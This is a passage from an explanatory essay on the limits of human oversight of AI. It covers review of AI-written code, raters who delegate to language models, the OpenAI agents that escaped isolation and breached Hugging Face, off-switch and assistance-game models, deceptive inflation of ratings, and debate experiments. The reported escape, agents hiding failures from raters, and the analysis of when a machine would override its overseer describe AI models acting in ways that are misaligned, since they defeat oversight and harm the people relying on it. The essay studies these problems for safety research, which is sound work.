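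Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. The company's total output rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

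The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The amount of careful review per person stayed the same while the amount of code grew, as one would expect if neither habit nor trust had changed. The falling percentages alone therefore don't show that reviewers became lazy or too trusting. Reviewers also didn't approve AI-written code more easily than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company had labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review, and took about 20% longer from first review to merging.

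Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that the company merged and the share that reversed an earlier change both stayed roughly flat. The flat merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because the review that decides what to merge had become lighter. The flat reversal rate is better evidence, since careless review should let through more changes that later have to be undone. It suggests that the comments reviewers no longer wrote had seldom prevented serious mistakes, or that the automated reviewers caught the same ones. But some defects take more than a few months to surface, and others never lead anyone to reverse a change. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not suddenly drop. The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32% as the total tripled from a small base, so their number grew roughly ninefold. The company therefore now relies heavily on one of those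 two explanations being true.

Other organisations show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, or to about 40% among projects that stayed active throughout. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such AI agents were in use. In another sample of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review.

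Sending an overseer more requests, a natural response to dangerous agents, can lead her to stop fewer dangerous actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that the safest policy sends her fewer than all of the actions. In an invented example, an agent takes 500 actions a day, ten of them dangerous. If a filter sends her the 50 that look riskiest, including eight of the dangerous ones, and she catches 80% of the dangerous actions she sees, she stops 6.4 on average. If it sends her all 500 and her catch rate falls to 30%, she stops three. The paper's results come from a model instead of observed reviewers, so the best number of requests is an open question.

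Anthropic has taken most approval decisions away from the user. In August 2026 it made *auto mode* the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI model checks each risky step and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond the task. In the experiment with paid testers, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. An earlier version did less well on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped during Anthropic's own work. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who had been approving every action carefully.

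If auto mode blocks three steps in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands control back to the user. She then has to judge a case that the agent and the automated check could not resolve, perhaps after hours without making a decision. Auto mode removes most of the habituation and workload, but a designer who relies on her at that point assumes that she has kept her skill and still understands the situation.

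### Raters who use language models

Some overseers are *raters*, whom developers pay to compare or score a model's answers. Developers use the scores to train and test the model, assuming that the scores express human judgement. But a rater paid a fixed sum per task can earn more by having a language model do the work.

In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues paid a few dozen people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from the workers' keystrokes and the style of the summaries that between 33% and 46% had used a language model. In a larger follow-up, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025, the share was about 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling pasting, cut that share by about half. In 2025 Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero reported that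 34% of participants on Prolific, a similar service, said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions.

All three studies concern writing tasks. Choosing the better of two answers takes less time than writing, so raters may have less to gain from using a language model. But raters who do use one are harder to catch, because a click has no writing style to reveal it. The studies therefore show that many paid workers will give a task to a language model when they can, but not what share of ratings is affected. If the share is large, a developer who thinks people are checking its model is relying on another language model that it neither chose nor tested.

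Mitchell and colleagues describe a related risk with agents. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train on it. A tired user approves whatever is easy to skim, so training would favour confident, simplified summaries, which make the next user less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and report no cases of it.

### Who noticed at OpenAI

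In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in an internal security evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI expected its staff to notice trouble in such an evaluation, with help from monitoring tools and an on-call team.

OpenAI staff noticed warning signs well before the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw in late May that models under test were getting past their isolation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The on-call staff investigated and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The break-in began two weeks later, on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had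 probably been responsible.

In the technical account that accompanied *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepted that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. The staff on call saw the alert but misjudged it. One possible reason is a collective form of learned trust that the sociologist Diane Vaughan, in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, called the *normalisation of deviance*. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights that returned safely, and came to regard the damage as acceptable. Staff who had known since May that models were getting out, without visible harm, might have regarded another sign of it in June as acceptable too.

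That is a guess, and frequent false alarms would produce the same decision. Security evaluations are meant to provoke suspicious behaviour, so monitoring tools probably raise many alerts during them. Judging the decision of 27 June fairly requires knowing how many similar alerts the staff had handled that month and how many were false.

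## Mathematical models of the human overseer in AI alignment

Developers also make assumptions about human behaviour when they train AI systems, and they write these assumptions as equations. Nobody has written down everything people want from a household robot or a chatbot, so developers have the system infer it from what people do, such as which of two answers they choose or when they press a stop button. But people make mistakes, so their actions are an imperfect guide to what they want. If a driver misses her usual exit, an observer who thinks drivers never make mistakes has to conclude that she meant to drive past it.

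An AI system that infers what a person wants from her behaviour needs a *human model*, a mathematical account of how her choices depend on what she wants. Researchers usually represent her wants by a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each outcome, and they call inferring it from her behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), most methods use one of three human models. In one, people always choose the best action, and in the other two their choices are partly random. Overseers who miss rare targets or approve whatever the computer suggests fit none of the three well.

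### The noisily rational model

In the *noisily rational* model, people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and they make fewer when more is at stake. The probability that a person chooses action a is proportional to exp(β × V(a)), where V(a) is the action's value to her, including its later consequences. β measures how reliable she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she picks the best option almost every time.

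If there are only two options, A and B, their probabilities must add up to 1, so

P(A over B) = exp(βV(A)) / [exp(βV(A)) + exp(βV(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[V(A) − V(B)]))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(βV(A)) gives the second form, which depends only on the difference in value. With β = 1, a person chooses an answer that is better by 1 about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 3 about 95% of the time.

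Developers use this rule in reverse when they train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a program looks for the scores that make their choices most probable. If raters choose A 73% of the time, the program scores it 1 higher than B. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. They cannot infer β from the choices, because doubling every score and halving β leaves all the probabilities the same, so they set it to a constant.

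The model accounts poorly for mistakes. When Paul Christiano and colleagues used the comparison rule to train simulated robots in 2017, they also assumed that raters answered at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes slip however large the difference between the options. This correction still treats mistakes as random, so they average out over many raters, but tired or trusting overseers mostly err in one direction. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, 86.4% approved a clearly dangerous command. With β = 1, the comparison rule implies that approving it was worth ln(0.864/0.136) ≈ 1.85 more to them than refusing. Adding more testers would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

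### Assistance games

A robot that has learned someone's reward function should not adopt it as its own. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give the example of a robot that watches a person make coffee every morning and should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself. They add that someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot is left on the heat.

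"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes what researchers now call an *assistance game*. It has two players, a human who knows the reward function and a robot that starts with only a probability for each possible reward function. Both receive the human's reward. Nobody has to instruct the human to teach or the robot to learn, because both gain if the robot finds out what the human wants.

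In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot sees what she made and then produces either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, and the robot reasonably makes 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52 ≈ 47.8. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51. She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's. A designer should therefore expect people to behave differently once they know a machine is learning from them.

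Assistance games are difficult to solve because the robot must reason about a person who is reasoning about the robot. Most early studies used small grid worlds with at most about ten possible rewards. *AssistanceZero* (2025) addresses a Minecraft-like building game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions for problems in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in one step.

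*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. Over time, these achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. But the guarantee is for a pair of algorithms, one of which the human has to follow. That algorithm is a script in Akrich's sense, and the proof does not address whether real users would keep to it.

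When a robot serves several people, any of them may gain by exaggerating their preferences. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) examines a case in which people show their preferences by choosing among options before the robot acts for all of them. Someone who wants to mislead the robot has to choose an option she likes less, which reduces her incentive to mislead it.

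### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the machine instead aims to benefit a person but is unsure what would benefit her. When considering an action, it can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off, an outcome worth 0.

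Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A person who never errs would allow the action only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

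This is more than 2 if e is below 0.4, so the machine should defer even to someone who is wrong more than a third of the time. The result changes as the machine becomes more confident.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring wins if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10e | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% |

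If the stakes are equal on both sides, the machine should defer to the person only when the person's error rate is no higher than the chance that the machine's own action is bad. A machine that is 99% confident its action is good should therefore ignore an overseer who errs 2% of the time, and few overseers in experiments have been that reliable.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person about a proposed action. It gains if, as far as it knows, the action could be either good or bad, because it learns which from her decision. They also show that a machine certain of the action's value should defer only if the person never errs. They accept that a machine can sometimes be right to override people, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch.

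If a machine's confidence is justified, the person is better off when the machine ignores her mistakes, but unjustified confidence is dangerous. Suppose the machine puts the chance that its action is good at 90% when it is really 60%, and the person errs 20% of the time. The machine acts at once, which is worth 2, although deferring would have been worth 4. Ryan Carey made a similar point in 2018 with examples in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Eliezer Yudkowsky's related objection, the problem of *fully updated deference*, is that once the machine has learned everything it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them, even if it started from wrong assumptions and reached the wrong conclusion.

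A designer might respond by making the machine very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more uncertainty than the evidence supports makes the machine less useful, and that its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

The single error rate also hides a distinction that matters for real overseers. Let m be the chance that the person allows a bad action, f the chance that she blocks a good one, and p the chance that the action is good. Deferring then beats acting at once if

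(1 − p) × (1 − m) > p × f

An overseer who approves everything has m = 1 and f = 0, so both sides are zero and deferring is worth as much as acting. The machine gains nothing by disabling her switch, but she provides no protection. A developer who tested only whether the machine waits for approval would not discover that the oversight had become nominal. If the delay from waiting reduces the payoff even slightly, the machine does better without her.

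Later work relaxed the original assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any machine beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's best choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the person and the machine see different things, so even a perfectly rational person can make wrong decisions because she lacks information. If she would wrongly stop one good action in five for this reason, a machine that is justifiably 95% confident its action is good does better to act without asking, unless it can show her what it knows.

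### People who teach and people who merely act

If people behave differently when they are teaching, a machine learning from them has to determine whether they are teaching. Suppose a robot is certain that it may use the pavement but assigns a probability of 1/2 to being allowed on the grass. It then observes a person taking the pavement. If she is just going somewhere, she would take the pavement half the time even if grass were allowed, so the robot should lower the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. If she is teaching, she would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, to show the robot that it was, so the robot should conclude that grass is forbidden.

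Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse. They call people who simply pursue their goal *literal* and people who choose actions to inform the robot *pedagogic*, and use the same words for robots that expect each kind of person. They prove that a literal robot with a pedagogic person always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The proof has two steps:

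1. A teacher adjusts her behaviour to help the literal robot, so that pair does at least as well as a literal robot with a literal person.
2. The literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person, so those two do at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

They then used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which deducted points. Some participants were only collecting points for themselves, while others knew that another person would learn from their route. Robots had to infer from these routes which colours were safe. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did badly with people acting for themselves. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant.

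One reason is that not everyone who set out to teach did so as the model assumed. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, and Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to unknown differences between people and the model.

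Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people better did not help. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that better predictions can even lead to worse inferences. The example can be recast with nine walkers. Three want to reach A, and two of them turn left while one goes straight. Six want to reach B, and two of them go straight while four turn right. One model matches these frequencies. A second wrongly predicts that people who want B go straight two-thirds of the time. Both models treat the two destinations as equally likely beforehand. When someone goes straight, the accurate model gives A and B even odds, while the inaccurate one gives B a two-thirds chance, which is correct because two of the three people who go straight want B.

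The second model does better only because its error cancels out another error, the assumption that A and B are equally popular. A developer who corrects one part of a model of a human can therefore make the system's conclusions worse until she corrects the other parts too.

### Wants and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot determine both a human model and a reward function. A developer therefore cannot avoid choosing a human model by having the machine learn both from behaviour alone. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases, but an observer sees only the actions.

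Suppose an overseer approves every request an AI agent makes. At least four explanations fit:

- She wants to prevent harm, but habituation has made her careless.
- She wants exactly what she approves, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants the opposite of what she approves, and she gets every decision wrong.
- She wants nothing in particular and always clicks the same button.

All four predict the same clicks. Watching her longer would not help tell them apart, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

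Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that already describes what the overseer does needs only a few more lines to label that behaviour as what she wants. An explanation that includes her biases needs a longer program, because it has to specify which biases she has, how strong they are and when they apply. Simplicity therefore favours explanations that nobody believes, in which she wants whatever she does. It also cannot distinguish any explanation from one in which she has the opposite wants and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever she wants.

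Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claim about mirror images for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, citing evidence that people disagree about what counts as irrational and even change their own minds about it. The conjecture is plausible, but the practical conclusion does not depend on it, because the mirror image alone is enough to prevent simplicity from identifying the right explanation.

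People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they did not get from observation alone. Asking the overseer what she wants does not remove the need for such assumptions, because her answer is also behaviour that the machine has to interpret. Her answer helps only if designers build in the assumption that she knows what she wants and answers honestly, which is reasonable for many purposes.

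### The effect of small errors in the model

Every model of human behaviour is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the conclusions drawn from it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that small errors can have small or large effects. They prove that a person's behaviour can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead the machine to infer a badly wrong reward function. However, their proof relies on an unlikely person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the machine happens to observe.

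They then prove a more hopeful result under a condition called *strong log-concavity*, which roughly requires that the probability of each action change smoothly, with a single peak, as the reward function changes. For example, increasing how much someone enjoys chocolate should never make her switch from chocolate to vanilla. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most (2/c) × D. D measures how far the model is from the person's behaviour, so halving it halves the limit, and c is a constant that depends on how strongly the condition holds.

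Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program had to infer the pad's position from their flying. Its estimates became steadily more accurate as the researchers moved its human model from near-perfect play toward the way people actually played. This is encouraging, but the program had to learn only one number and already knew everything else about what the players wanted.

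Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared the harm done by human biases with the harm done by ignoring them. In simulations, a machine that knew which bias a person had could infer what the person wanted fairly well, sometimes better than it could from a rational person. A machine that assumed every person was noisily rational did far worse. One simulated person was short-sighted and walked to a nearby reward because she could not see a larger one further away. The machine that assumed she was noisily rational inferred that the distant reward could not be much better.

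Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They found that a tiny error in the discount rate, which measures how much less people value later rewards, can make the inferred rewards badly wrong, as can a tiny error in the machine's model of how actions lead to outcomes. A wrong value of β does no harm in their analysis, since it only rescales the rewards.

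The discount rate, γ, shows why. A reward one step from now is worth γ times as much as the same reward today. Suppose a reward function includes an extra term that adds γΦ on entering a state and subtracts Φ on leaving it, where Φ is any number assigned to that state. For a person who discounts at γ, losing Φ one step later exactly cancels gaining γΦ now. The term therefore never affects her choices, and a machine cannot infer from them whether it is there. If the machine uses 0.991 and her true rate is 0.990, the cancellation fails by 0.001 × Φ at each step. Since Φ has no limit, it could be 10,000, which would leave an error of 10 per step, enough to outweigh everything she cares about.

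This shows what a machine could infer, not what it usually would. A method that favours small numbers would probably not select a Φ of 10,000. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid the problem, provided the true one remains among them. They also criticise the earlier, more hopeful study for measuring error by the distance between two sets of numbers, because two reward functions can be close by that measure and still rank every course of action in opposite order.

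The two studies are compatible, because one bounds the average error under favourable conditions and the other describes the worst case. The reward models that developers fit to raters' choices have millions or billions of parameters, so fitting them leaves much more room for error than estimating the position of a landing pad. The reassuring result about β also assumes that β stays constant. If raters become less careful during the day, their afternoon choices make real differences in quality look smaller than their morning choices do.

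### Raters who see only part of the work

Even a rational and honest rater can mislead a machine if she does not see everything it did. In 2017 OpenAI described an experiment in which people compared short videos to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyses feedback from human raters who see only part of what an AI does. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log of the results. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages, so an empty log may mean that everything worked or that the agent hid a failure. The rater has to guess which happened, and her rating depends on that guess.

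Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all installations work. A working one is worth +10 to the user and a failed one −10. Hiding the messages costs the user 1, because failures become harder to repair. If the agent leaves the messages visible, its ratings average 0. If it hides them, every log is empty, and a rater who thinks that an empty log conceals a failure with probability q gives

10 × (1 − q) − 10 × q = 10 − 20q

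Training on these ratings favours hiding the messages whenever q is below 50%. A rater who has learned to trust the agent might put q at 10%, and would give an average rating of 8 to work that is worth −1. She applies her standards correctly to what she believes happened, so training her to rate more consistently would not help.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the agent makes its work look better than it is. They also describe *overjustification*, in which an agent gives up some real value to make its good work more visible, for example by filling the log with messages the user does not need. They prove that, under certain conditions, training on such ratings produces one or both behaviours.

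A developer who knows what raters could see, and what they assume about the rest, can partly correct their ratings for what they couldn't see. If she knows that a rater puts the probability of failure, q, at 10%, she can read a rating of 8 as 0.9 times the value of a success plus 0.1 times the value of a failure. But this requires a model of what raters believe in addition to a model of how they choose. Even if the model of their beliefs is right, some ambiguity can remain, because different reward functions may produce the same ratings of everything the rater can observe. The correction fails altogether if the rater has passed the task to a language model, whose beliefs may differ greatly from the rater's.

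### Learning the model or keeping several

Researchers have tried to make machines less dependent on a single fixed human model, for example by learning part of the model from data. Siddharth Reddy and colleagues inferred people's goals together with their mistaken beliefs about how a device works, which made the inferred goals more accurate. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases more generally from their behaviour on several similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's group concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

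In 2025 Leon Lang and Patrick Forré proposed a way to model raters' beliefs, which they presented as preliminary. They suggested that a large AI model trained on human writing may already represent what people would believe after seeing a given log, and that a developer could use those representations to interpret ratings. This would replace an assumption about raters with one about the AI model, which someone would have to test against real raters.

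A machine can also keep several models of its overseer and adjust the weight it gives each one as evidence comes in. Suppose it assigns a 10% chance that an action is harmful, and the overseer approves the action. If the machine assumes that she is careful, refusing 90% of harmful actions and no harmless ones, her approval lowers the chance of harm to about 1%. If it assumes that she approves everything, the chance stays at 10%. A machine that initially gives the two models equal weight puts the chance at about 6% after her approval, and so still has reason to seek a second opinion.

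Ordinary approvals would reveal little about which model is right, because both kinds of overseer approve good actions. A planted request that the developer knows to be harmful would reveal more. If the overseer approves it, the probability that she is careful falls from 50% to about 9%, and her next approval lowers the chance that the action she approves is harmful only from 10% to about 9.3%. The test avoids the difficulty of separating wants from errors because the developer supplies the normative assumption that nobody in this job wants the planted action to go ahead.

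Skalse and Abate suggest combining observed behaviour with other kinds of evidence, checking the learned reward function before relying on it, and designing machines to act cautiously in case the function is wrong. Milli and Dragan suggest changing the machine to suit the person. A simple machine that interprets people literally may be easier to teach, because they can predict what it will conclude from their actions. This predictability would also be easier to test than a theory of human error, since a developer could ask users what they expect the machine to learn from a demonstration and compare their answers with what it learns.

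## People as judges of arguments they cannot check

An overseer may see everything an AI system has done and still be unable to tell whether the work is correct. Someone who cannot read code, for example, cannot check a program by looking at it. The factory operators Bainbridge described had the same difficulty with the computers they were supposed to check. AI researchers call the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors *scalable oversight*.

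People can often follow an argument they could not have thought of themselves, and one proposed solution relies on this. A juror who knows no chemistry can still see that a forensic expert has contradicted himself once the opposing lawyer reads out both statements. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a similar contest to train AI systems. Two systems give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person then decides which gave the most true and useful information, and the developer trains both systems to win.

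### What debate assumes about the judge

Suppose a person asks two systems where to go on holiday, and one suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The system arguing for Alaska points out that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and its opponent replies that an express service takes two weeks. If the Alaska system has no further objection, Bali wins. As the judge, she only has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough, and doesn't need to think of the passport herself. If both systems are skilled, this short exchange also stands in for many longer ones, because the losing system would have raised a stronger objection if it had one.

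Irving and colleagues prove a version of this for idealised debaters. By watching two perfect debaters, a judge who could check only short proofs unaided can settle questions whose full argument would be far too long to read, such as who wins a complicated board game from a given position. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters chose the pixels.

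Whether this works with people depends on the behavioural assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to refute in front of the particular judge. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while an honest opponent needs to find only one flaw. But the flaw matters only if the judge recognises it when the opponent points it out, and gives it more weight than her earlier beliefs or the liar's confident style.

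### Testing people before machines

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that whether debate works depends on how people judge it, so researchers should test it on people first. They expected debate to amplify a judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. A judge who corrects her biases when someone points them out would reach better verdicts than she could alone, but one who enjoys having her biases confirmed would reward debaters for doing so. Debate might therefore work only for judges above some threshold of ability, and nobody knew whether most people were above it.

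AI systems in 2019 could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed replacing both debaters with people. One expert in a field would argue for the true answer, another for a false one, and a layperson would judge. Researchers could then look for unusually good judges, or train them, before any AI system depended on their verdicts. A failure would also be useful, because developers would have time to find another method.

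Such a test needs debaters who are good at lying. If honest debaters win only because their opponents have little practice at lying, the result is not evidence about an AI system that has practised millions of times. In Irving and Askell's informal trials, two people argued about whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and the honest one usually won. But a judge could expose the liar by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. This works because people invent details slowly, which might not be true of an AI system.

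They also tried debates about theoretical computer science. In one, even the layperson who sat through the debate believed the liar, because he had misunderstood the question and the honest expert never found out. In a later debate the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the liar. These are only two debates, but a theory with idealised judges leaves out failures like this misunderstanding.

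### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes more extensive trials that OpenAI ran in late 2019. People with some expertise debated physics puzzles that confuse most people. At first the dishonest debater could often evade challenges by calling the question ambiguous and changing the subject. The researchers then made debaters state exactly which claim was in dispute, and let them cross-examine each other so that nobody could quietly change what a word meant.

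These rules helped, but they exposed a problem the researchers could not fix. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called it *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains an error somewhere, and neither debater knows where.

A simplified version of their example uses the number 8,051. An honest debater can know from a quick test that 8,051 isn't prime without knowing what divides it. Her opponent claims that it is prime and argues in two steps that no number from 2 to 50 divides it and that no number from 51 to 89 does. These steps cover every case because a number that isn't prime always has a factor between 2 and its square root, which is just under 90 here. One of the steps must be false, and anyone with a calculator can discover that it is the second, because 83 divides 8,051.

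However, if the number has 600 digits and is the product of two well-chosen primes, nobody knows a practical way to find them. The honest debater can say only that one of the two steps is wrong. Her opponent doesn't know which one either, and can make the same vague complaint about her proof.

The judge could check some steps herself. Suppose honest and dishonest arguments both have 100 steps, and a dishonest one has a single false step. A judge who considers the two kinds equally likely checks ten steps at random and finds nothing wrong. The probability that the argument is dishonest falls only from 50% to about 47%. If the dishonest argument had needed 20 false steps to reach its conclusion, ten checks would have found at least one of them about 90% of the time.

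Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for errors, or robust enough to be right unless they contain many. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument. Having the AI system write out its whole argument would not help. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument that is short in terms the system can follow may be impossibly long in steps a person can judge.

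They did not expect the prime-number trick to fool anyone for long, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on solving a famously hard problem. They worried more about the physics arguments, because they found no feature that distinguished the dishonest ones from honest ones. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so better debaters might have found them.

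### Experiments with human judges

Later researchers mostly gave debaters access to a text the judge could not see, an advantage that is easy to control. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about long stories. Two debaters argued for different answers and could quote passages, and the judge could question them between turns. Earlier experiments with the same kind of question but only one or two turns had found no significant benefit from debate.

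The experiment compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. The debaters were skilled, since half of New York University's debate team took part. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the experiment, reports that judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

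These effects are large, but the judge in both experiments lacked only access to a text she could have understood. A genuine quotation therefore gave her evidence she could rely on and understand at once. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate without this advantage, using AI models as judges, and it no longer consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

More recent trials have used questions on which people already hold mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and others, 2025) found that debate raised judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while advice from a single AI system lowered it by 1.3%.

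*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 507 people on unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of them began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

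The debate group's 16-point improvement looks larger than it is because the group started below 50%. Random guessing after the debate would have raised its score by almost nine points. Judging by the percentages, the group also appears to have had only about 90 people, so its final score could plausibly be due to chance. A larger sample, which included people who later discussed the debate in groups, reached 61.3% before those discussions, which is stronger evidence that people learned something. Judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time.

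Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks can win a debate. They had AI systems debate who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim that sets the judge's first impression. Across 369 judges, the tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side's speeches had been altered.

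This is a warning about judges, but it understates what debate can do. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to expose the trick. They also kept only the versions that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, which made the tricks stronger than average.

Overall, judges did little better than chance. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but each story was always argued in the same order, so two of the four stories may just have been easier to judge.

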